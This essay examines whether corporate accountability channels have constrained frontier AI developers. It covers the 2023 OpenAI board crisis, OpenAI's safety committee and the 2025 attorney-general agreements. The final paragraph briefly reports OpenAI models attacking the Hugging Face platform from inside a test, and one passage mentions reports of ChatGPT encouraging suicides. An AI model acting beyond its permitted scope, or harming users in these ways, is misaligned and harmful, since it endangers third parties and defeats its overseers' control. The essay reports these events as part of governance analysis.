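# Whether corporate accountability channels have constrained frontier AI developers

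## What accountability means and how its effect can be tested

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. An accountability channel is a way for a company's directors, employees or investors, or for the press, courts or legislatures, to demand an explanation from the company, judge the answer and impose a consequence.

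Whether these channels work matters to a wider dispute about who should build advanced AI. One objection to having governments build it is that a state, especially one at war, may escape the boards, courts and investors that a company has to face. This objection carries weight only if boards, courts and investors have actually constrained companies. Here, a constraint means a change in what a developer trains, tests or releases that it would not have made without the channel. Neither the existence of a board nor a company's assurance that it listens proves that such a change occurred.

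### The parts of accountability

Scholars of public administration define accountability more narrowly than people do in everyday use, where the word is often little more than praise for an organisation that behaves well. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written with the institutions of the European Union in mind, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever can call for an explanation, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens counts seven elements, which for companies reduce to four: someone entitled to ask, information, a judgment and a consequence.

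The consequence only has to be possible, but without that possibility, in Bovens's view, the actor is merely providing information as it pleases. The consequence can be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as publicity that ruins a career. The forum does not have to impose it. An ombudsman who exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can read the report and put pressure on the minister.

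Transparency alone therefore does not meet the definition, because a company can publish a safety report that no particular body has to read or can act on. Public consultation before a decision may be valuable, but it also does not qualify because it does not involve justifying past conduct. Control is broader than accountability, since a founder with a majority of the votes can direct a company by giving instructions, without anyone having to explain their conduct.

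Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, shows what happens when one part of accountability is missing. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, written for Just Security by a founding member of the Board, describes a case in which Meta took down an anti-scam video posted by Taiwanese authorities. The Board overturned the removal, and Meta reversed its decision because the Board's rulings on individual cases are binding. The Board's broader recommendations are not binding, and if Meta declines one, the most it faces is a published note saying so. The other parts are just as necessary. If Meta withheld the facts of a case, the Board would have to guess. If the Board collected the facts but never ruled, it would only be keeping records. If it had no right to take up cases, Meta would explain its decisions only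 when it chose to.

The definition is harder to apply to companies than to public bodies, because officials usually have a formal duty to account to somebody, while a company has no such duty to most outsiders. Bovens leaves open whether interest groups and public panels amount to full accountability, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction. An open letter from staff or a press campaign has the same weakness unless the company stands to lose something by ignoring it.

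### Who controls the developers

OpenAI is a for-profit company under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board, and that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through the same kind of shares. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

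Two of these companies went public only recently. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, raising $75 billion and $81.3 billion respectively, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders got little say, though they can still sell their shares or sue. Anthropic told buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

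Accountability requires an actor and a forum that are at least partly separate. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, so the other shareholders cannot vote him out. At OpenAI, the separation is thin because the boards overlap. When the company took its present form in October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive, also sat on the board of the company it controls. OpenAI undertook to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.

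Anthropic's trust is more independent of management. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can elect and remove directors who could, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's prospectus, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even a power that looks absolute in a charter may fail when used, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed its chief executive in 2023.

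### What directors owe, and what owners risk

Directors owe their company fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its shareholders above their own. In Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, judges rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors without a personal stake made in good faith. Shareholders can also sue directors who made no honest attempt to monitor the company's central risks, though they seldom win. Fiduciary duty works fairly well against self-dealing and neglect. It does much less to restrain a board that knowingly takes a large risk for profit, and it offers no remedy to members of the public harmed by the company's product.

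A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists three things Anthropic's board must balance: "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders", the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and its specific public purpose. Anthropic has warned investors that balancing these interests could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

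A public benefit corporation (PBC) can forgo profit for its public purpose, but the law does not oblige it to. PBC status mainly protects directors from shareholders who would complain about the lost profit. Under Delaware's statute, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against that purpose, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. People outside the company cannot sue on this ground, even though the purpose is supposed to benefit them. The PBC form therefore widens what directors should be able to justify but adds no new forum to which they must answer.

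Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If a company harms someone, the victim can claim against the company's assets but normally not against its owners' houses and savings. This changes little for ordinary accidents, because the company can pay. But if a company with assets of $1 trillion risks causing $3 trillion of damage, it can lose at most $1 trillion, so the threat of damages deters it as if the harm were a third of its real size. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof for the other $2 trillion. The problem grows with the size of the possible catastrophe, which is why it comes up so often in discussions of frontier AI.

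### Five levels of effect

The five-step scale below is meant only for comparing cases as different as a boardroom dispute, a lawsuit and a staff petition. It is not an established measure in the scholarly literature.

| Level | What the company did | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A dated demand, and a reasonable time without reply or change |
| 1 | Spoke or disclosed something | The statement or document, with a date after the demand |
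| 2 | Changed its terms or procedures | The text before and after, the date of effect, and some sign that staff apply it |
| 3 | Delayed or altered training or a release | The earlier plan, what happened instead, and grounds for linking the difference to the channel |
| 4 | Stopped or reversed something | Proof that the work was under way or the decision made, that it ended, and that it did not resume in another form |

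Suppose employees write a letter asking their company to test a new model for one more month. If the chief executive replies that he takes their concerns seriously, the effect is at level 1. If the company adopts a rule requiring an extra month of tests for every model, the effect is at level 2. If the company delays the release from March to April because of the letter, the effect is at level 3, and if it abandons the model, the effect is at level 4.

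Constraint in the full sense normally begins at level 3. A change of procedure can qualify at a lower level if it alters what the developer tests, but a new committee that approves every proposal does not qualify. The scale does not measure whether a decision was wise, so stopping a harmless project under pressure would still be level 4.

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues call on developers, governments and investors to state publicly who can halt a training run or a release, who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. They say an adequate answer must include a named person with the authority to decide, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. An admission that nobody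 has yet used or tested the stop is also acceptable. Without either, they regard the authority to stop as a claim rather than a fact.

Rosenbacke and colleagues' test applies to a power before anyone needs it, while the five levels apply to an event after it has happened, so the two can give different results. A company could name an officer, give the date of her appointment and admit that she has never stopped anything. It would pass the test but show no effect above level 2. Another company might postpone a release after a week of bad headlines, which is level 3, even though nobody there has clear authority to halt anything. The event is better evidence of whether channels have constrained companies, while the named person and the tested stop are better evidence of whether channels will constrain them next time.

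Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against treating the scale as a ranking. Frequent stops may mean that supervision is vigilant, or that problems are getting past earlier stages. They would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop became necessary. A long run of effects at levels 1 and 2 can also precede a disaster. They note that the Swiss financial supervisor used many of its broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

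The paper warrants some caution. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. It supports its case with governance theory and fifty historical mechanisms, from the Roman veto to the aircraft flight recorder, but this evidence doesn't show how AI companies behave. It is still sound as a checklist for distinguishing powers that work from powers that exist only in name.

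### Why the record is hard to read

A channel can deter conduct without outsiders seeing it. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policy in advance. An engineer may drop a risky proposal because she expects the safety committee to refuse it, and outsiders then see a committee that has never refused anything. A channel that appears to sit at level 0 may therefore be working rather well. But the same argument could be made for any channel, including a useless one. It deserves credit only when there is evidence for it, such as a draft that changed before review, testimony from people who were present, or a difference in conduct between companies with and without the channel. A drill of the kind Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would also help, because it would show whether the threat behind the deterrence is real.

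Companies may credit a channel with changes that suited them anyway. OpenAI writes that it completed its 2025 restructuring "after nearly a year of engaging in constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers. The restructuring also made it easier for OpenAI to raise capital, and readers can't tell from the company's account alone which terms the officials extracted and which OpenAI would have offered unprompted. The company's plans before the officials intervened are much better evidence than its description of the outcome, as is any sign that the change cost it money or limited its freedom of action. Companies that give in to pressure also have reason to understate its effect, for example by blaming a delay on engineering, to avoid inviting more pressure. Often several groups apply pressure at once, which makes even a clear effect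 hard to attribute to one of them.

Most internal decisions are confidential. The public sees the models a company releases but rarely hears about the training runs it cancels. Known cases come largely from leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own announcements, so dramatic quarrels and flattering stories are more likely to become public than routine refusals.

Secrecy makes it harder to show that an oversight body has failed, as well as that it has worked. The article in Just Security faults OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the group of Foundation directors that oversees safety, because its existence did not stop the company from adding mental health features to its chatbot despite calls for caution. But the article also notes that the committee's decisions are not public. The company could have added the features whether the committee approved them with little scrutiny, insisted on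 safeguards first, or never considered them.

A partial remedy would be to publish that a decision exists even when its contents must stay secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this rule for both companies and governments, including defence and intelligence programmes, where they think public records are scarcest and the danger of irreversible harm is greatest.

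## The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and a co-founder. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Few boards had a stronger legal position, since no shareholder could vote the directors out and the law required them to put the organisation's mission ahead of its profits. The episode is therefore a good test of how much control a board's formal powers give it over a company that depends on scarce staff and large amounts of outside funding.

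### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, far more than donors were likely to give, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. They therefore created OpenAI LP, a company that could raise money from investors and pay its staff partly in equity, and put it under the control of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Returns to investors and employees were capped at a fixed multiple, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

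OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after the investment had returned $1 billion. If the stake eventually earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. Otherwise, investors and staff had the same reason to want growth as at any other start-up.

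A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, points out that the 100-fold cap applied only to the first round of investment and that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the multiple of 100 to Microsoft's eventual investment of about $13 billion and calculates a ceiling of $1.3 trillion, whereas a multiple of nine would give $117 billion.

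Nonprofit directors owe duties of care and loyalty, as company directors do, but a nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe those duties to its charitable purposes. OpenAI's stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. If the directors neglected that purpose, usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general could sue them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, described the directors' duty as a "legally enforceable obligation to advance the charitable mission above all else".

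OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to try, and that they would be wise to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board even as its investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with conventional stock.

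### Five days in November

Three directors left during 2023, which reduced the board from nine members to six. Two of the six were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chairman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority to remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was four, so dismissing Altman without Brockman's support required the votes of Sutskever and all three outsiders.

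The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. He learned of the decision on a video call, minutes before it took effect. The board announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. The announcement gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned within hours, Fortune (2023) reported, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft had received little notice, and its share price fell.

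Over the weekend, investors began trying to bring Altman back. The Information reported that they included the investment firms Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital, and Bloomberg News named Microsoft and another investment firm, Thrive Capital. None of them had a vote on the board, but they drew up a list of possible replacement directors that reportedly included Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. The Verge reported that on Saturday the board agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but then missed the deadline for doing so.

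Thrive was also preparing to lead a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees had had few chances to sell, and the sale could turn some of their shares into cash. At that valuation, a stake of 0.001 per cent was worth $860,000 on paper. The dismissal put the sale at risk. *Amoral Drift* cites reports that outside investors were withdrawing from such purchases and considering valuing their OpenAI equity at zero.

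On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, now wanted to rehire him. The board refused and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, after two other candidates reportedly declined. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, turned down a deal that could have merged his company with OpenAI. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there and assured OpenAI's employees that it would have jobs for all of them.

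By Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter article, reports that at one meeting Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the board explained its decision or resigned within thirty minutes. Another newsletter article, *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, reports that Shear also threatened to resign if the board did not provide evidence of wrongdoing.

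The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November. Taylor became chairman of a new board with D'Angelo and the economist Lawrence Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. The share sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its $29 billion valuation the year before.

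### What participants and investigators said later

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, in an interview reported by Fortune (2024). She accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. She said he had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Toner, two executives had complained to the board of "psychological abuse" and supplied supporting screenshots. She added that many employees had backed Altman partly because they feared retaliation if they did not.

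Toner is defending her own decision, but others shared her doubts. Fortune (2025) noted later reporting that Murati and Sutskever had both questioned Altman's suitability before the dismissal. Semafor's summary of an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for The New Yorker, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), describes memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, that amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and others had assembled about 70 pages of internal messages and documents at the board's request. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that some former insiders and board-level figures considered Altman too untrustworthy to oversee powerful AI. The directors therefore had much more to go on than one vague sentence,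 but the file contained allegations, and outsiders have not been able to test most of them.

The law firm WilmerHale, which conducted the official investigation, interviewed dozens of people and examined 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024). It found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board, but also that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's summary added that the directors had acted within their discretion and not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. In March 2024 the new board unanimously backed Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat.

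WilmerHale's finding is hard to assess because the firm released no written report. The New Yorker found that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. Readers have only a few sentences, chosen by the company whose chief executive was under investigation. They cannot see which allegations the lawyers examined, which they found to be true, or what standard of conduct would have "mandated" removal. The finding that the board did not have to dismiss Altman is also compatible with the view that it was right to do so.

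Some of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. Nadella said Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment, which weakened Musk's complaint about the investments but has little bearing on whether Altman had been candid with his board. Shivon Zilis, one of the directors who had left earlier in 2023, also testified. The judge ruled that existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the trial, so the court did not examine whether safety concerns had justified the dismissal.

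### Formal power and the power to survive its use

OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss the chief executive, and no court intervened. They reversed the dismissal themselves because other people could withhold things that OpenAI needed.

| Who | What they could withhold | What weakened or strengthened their hand |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Altman's job and seats on the board | It needed people willing to run the company |
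| Employees | Their work and knowledge | Leaving put their shares at risk, but Microsoft offered them jobs |
| Microsoft | Computing power and further money | Its own investment would suffer if OpenAI collapsed |
| Other investors | New capital and the purchase of staff shares | They had no votes and had accepted that the mission came first |

OpenAI probably depended on Microsoft's computers more than on anything else. Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. But doing so would also have damaged Microsoft's investment, and offering jobs to OpenAI's employees was a less damaging way to apply pressure. Employees who had hesitated to resign no longer had to look for work, and could expect to have the same colleagues and chief executive at Microsoft.

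The order of events suggests that the staff decided the outcome. Investors had been pressing the board since Saturday, yet on Sunday it still refused to reinstate Altman and appointed Shear. It agreed to bring Altman back little more than a day after nearly the whole workforce threatened to leave. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but with almost nobody left to carry out their instructions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the board had reportedly agreed in principle on Saturday to resign, before the employees' letter existed. The pressures also reinforced each other, since Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat more credible and the endangered share sale gave them another reason to make it.

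The old directors still had bargaining power because only they could appoint their successors. They used it to keep D'Angelo on the board, keep Altman and Brockman off it for the time being, and obtain an investigation. These terms were a change of procedure, which is level 2 on the scale set out earlier. No published account shows that the dismissal delayed a training run or altered a model, so it does not count as a constraint in the sense used here.

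### Was it about safety, candour or money?

Many people concerned about AI risk saw the episode as money overriding a safety check. OpenAI's structure gives this view some support, since the company had created an independent board so that it could put the mission before profit. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, first published on a Columbia Law School blog, argues that if the directors were assessing whether Altman was advancing the nonprofit's purposes, they were doing what the law required. It adds that the employees' letter might have meant more if its signers had not stood to profit from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion.

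The claim that the board acted to stop something dangerous is weakly supported. The directors mentioned no unsafe model in their announcement. Shear, whom they had appointed, denied that a disagreement over safety lay behind the dismissal, and the summary of WilmerHale's review is consistent with his account. Press reports at the time linked the decision to Q*, a research project that could reportedly solve mathematics problems at primary school level. Toner later gave other reasons. The case would be much stronger evidence of a defeated safety check if the board had halted a release and investors had forced the release to go ahead.

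The directors' action is more accurately attributed to concerns about candour than to concerns about safety, but the two were connected. A board cannot tell whether a model is safe by inspecting it, and most of what directors know comes from the managers they supervise. If Altman misinformed them about safety procedures, as Toner alleges, they could not have relied on his account of the next model either. In Bovens's terms, a forum cannot form a judgment without reliable information. A dispute about candour can therefore be a dispute about whether any oversight is possible, even when no particular product is at issue. Whether the OpenAI dispute was of this kind depends on how serious the misstatements were, which a written report could have shown.

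Neither account explains why so many staff turned against the board so quickly. The directors' own conduct explains much of this. They had gathered documents for their case but shared almost none of them with the employees, with Microsoft or, it seems, with the chief executive they had just hired. People who knew only that the board had lost confidence in Altman had little reason to risk the company to support the board. Even Murati and Sutskever, who had both raised doubts about Altman, signed the letter demanding that the board resign. They may still have had those doubts but thought that the collapse of OpenAI would be worse than his return.

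The directors may have had good reasons for saying so little. Their evidence came partly from executives who still worked with Altman, and publishing it could have exposed those executives to the retaliation that Toner described. Specific accusations might also have led to a lawsuit. But a board that cannot reveal its reasons to anyone needs a great deal of trust, and this one had not built much among the staff.

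In the best-supported account, the board dismissed Altman because it no longer believed what he told it, it then failed to persuade the people whose support it needed, and money made that failure much more damaging. The employees' letter does not show how many signed to protect the value of their shares, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because they were afraid to be among the few who had not signed.

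### "Amoral drift" and the case for better preparation

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a more general explanation. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to abandon their social commitments over time. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but polluting process, and a bidder who plans to use it offers shareholders more than the current share price. Even shareholders who dislike pollution have reason to sell, because one small holding will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds. The bidder therefore wins even though most owners would have preferred a clean company. Directors who foresee this may adopt the process themselves to keep the share price up and the bidder away. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a legal duty to maximize share value.

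The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI did this more thoroughly than almost any other company. The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong group. It needed scarce engineers and enormous computing power but could not pay for all of this in cash, so it paid partly in equity. Its employees and Microsoft therefore gained both a shareholder's interest in profit and the power to cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls such people and firms "superstakeholders". Ordinary salaried employees tend to prefer a stable employer, but employees with valuable shares have more to gain if a risky strategy succeeds and, in a booming market for AI talent, less to fear if it fails.

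*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) describes a more direct conflict between investors and the people who guard the mission, and argues that it may prove unmanageable. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to give up. The Harvard chapter better explains what happened in November 2023, because the investors had no votes and needed the employees' help. But the 2026 paper raises a problem that admirers of the old board tend to overlook. The directors chose their own successors and answered to hardly anyone except the attorneys general. Their independence made the dismissal possible, but it also meant that neither the staff nor the investors had chosen them or had much reason to defend them.

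The chapter says that it "can only speculate" about what happened. Its theory fits the outcome, but so would a simpler explanation, that staff rallied to a popular chief executive for reasons unrelated to equity. Comparing employees who held shares with those who held none, or had already sold them, would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Research on foundation-owned companies, which are common in parts of Europe, also counts against the idea that such structures must fail. The chapter reports that these companies have been fairly successful commercially and that some separation between the foundation's directors and the managers helps to preserve the mission. But the companies also do better when those directors think of themselves as owners, and the chapter suggests that OpenAI's board may have been too remote from the staff and from Microsoft to anticipate how they would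 react.

The main reply to the theory is that the board might have been able to uphold its decision if it had prepared better. Before the vote, it could have commissioned an outside report. It could have published a few examples that did not identify its sources, and promised the staff that the share sale would go ahead. It could also have secured Murati's support or found a permanent successor, and told Microsoft in time to discuss what would happen to its contracts. None of this required a different legal structure. The board needed the support of only enough of the 770 employees to keep the company running until the dispute eased. A letter with 400 signatures would still have meant a serious dispute, but the company could have continued under the board's control.

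Preparing for longer also carried risks. Anyone the directors consulted might have warned Altman, and he would have kept his job if he had won over one of the four directors. He would also have had time to organise his supporters before the vote rather than after it. Microsoft could still have offered to hire anyone who left. Even so, the board made such serious mistakes during those five days that its defeat does not show that a well-prepared board would also have lost.

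Some of the preparation would have had to begin years earlier. The Harvard chapter suggests granting employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it does not, or raising money through bonds that the company need not repay as long as it keeps to its social goals. These arrangements would give staff or owners a financial reason to support a cautious board. The chapter explains that they are difficult because safety is hard to measure, shares typically vest after about three years while some dangers may take far longer to appear, and few investors want bonds that pay worse when the company behaves well. OpenAI had neither arrangement in 2023. Its employees' wealth depended on the company's value, which they believed depended on Altman.

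## Safety committees, trusts and attorneys general after 2023

In 2023, OpenAI directors used a board's bluntest power when they dismissed Altman. OpenAI has since created a committee with the narrower power to hold back a particular model, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have obtained written commitments that the committee will keep that power. Anthropic relies instead on a trust that elects most of its directors. OpenAI's committee has delayed models, according to its chairman, which makes it the clearest case so far of an internal body affecting what a frontier developer releases, though outsiders know very little else about those delays.

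### How OpenAI's safety committee became independent

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, so he was helping to review his own decisions. He left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman, and on 15 September the nonprofit's board passed a resolution defining the committee's powers. OpenAI has not published the resolution.

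*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) described a committee of four. Three members, including the retired general Paul Nakasone, also sat on the board of OpenAI, whose models they were reviewing. The committee was therefore independent of management, but only its chairman, Kolter, was independent of the board.

Kolter told O'Brien that the October 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements mainly made those powers harder to remove. Until then, the board had been able to weaken the committee by resolution, the same way it had created it, and outsiders might not have known.

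### Why two state officials could bargain with OpenAI

A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or scattered to sue, so American states have their attorney general supervise charities on the public's behalf. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) notes that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general had this role because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there.

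In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run independently of its nonprofit. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and spent its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI had a strong reason to hurry, because the $6.6 billion it raised from investors in late 2024 would become debt unless it converted to a more conventional structure, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

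Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's proposed restructuring in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a parallel investigation that lasted a year and a half. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to separate the nonprofit from the business and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. On 28 October 2025 both attorneys general announced that they would not object to the revised plan.

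OpenAI's original proposal shows what the company would have done if left alone, and the final terms are very different. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) compares the two. Under the original proposal, the nonprofit would have had no special say over safety, and the attorneys general would have had almost nothing left to supervise. Under the final terms, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and keeps the safety committee. Its stake was worth about $130 billion, or 26 per cent of the company, compared with the $30 billion that news reports had mentioned in January. Musk, former employees and campaigners were also pressing OpenAI, so the attorneys general were not solely responsible for the changes. But they had the legal power to challenge the deal on the public's behalf, and they got terms that OpenAI had not offered, which is a clear effect at level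 2.

The restructuring left OpenAI's nonprofit in a weaker position than before. Its mission used to come before profit in every decision and now does so only in decisions about safety and security. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns. *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, argues that the final plan gave OpenAI most of what it had wanted from the start. Over a year of consultations, legal experts repeatedly told the article's author that OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its mission.

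Obsolete describes the decision as political, and the California memorandum partly supports this view. It opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs, tax revenue and growth in the state, and its first clause commits the company to keeping its headquarters there. Before the deal, OpenAI executives had reportedly told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California, and an attorney general who wants a company to stay and expand is less free to threaten it.

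The officials may also have influenced how ChatGPT behaves. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, and they called the recent deaths "unacceptable". On 27 October, the day before the approval, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. The timing suggests a connection, but a bereaved family had also sued the company, and nothing published shows which pressure mattered more.

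### What the agreements require

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October. Delaware's version is nearly the same. The clauses below bear most directly on how OpenAI develops and releases models.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Which decisions count as safety and security |
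| 9 | The SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit, with an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this field | The contract containing the right is not public |
| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Whether it can also halt training |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director, besides the SSC's chairman, serves only on the nonprofit's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
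| 17 | The company reports publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | What the report must contain, and when the first is due |
| 18 | Directors of the nonprofit meet the attorney general's office twice a year if asked, and senior company staff every quarter | Nothing requires either side to publish what they discuss |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, of the company's mission or of its own right to appoint directors | The attorney general gets notice, but would have to go to court to stop the change |

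Clause 8 is much stricter than the ordinary rule for PBCs, which lets directors balance profit against the public purpose. Suppose testers find that a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers, and that another month of work would probably fix the problem. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the danger against a month's lost revenue, but Clause 8 bars OpenAI's directors from considering the revenue at all.

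They could still argue that humanity would lose something if hospitals had to wait a month for the model, or that a less careful rival might take the lead. Clause 8 allows both arguments because they concern the mission, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they were sincere or commercially motivated. The mission is also broad. Mint points out that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return for 2024 no longer included the word "safely", which had appeared the year before.

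The nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company and will receive additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warned that this financial interest could bias the safety committee toward speed. Even a director who gives no thought to investors may want the nonprofit to have more money for curing diseases.

Clause 11 mentions stopping a release, but a model can do damage before its release. This gap became important within nine months, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from inside a test in July 2026. The committee may have been able to prevent the attack by requiring safeguards, since clause 9 covers practices in "model development" as well as deployment. However, the resolution and contract are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how far that authority reaches.

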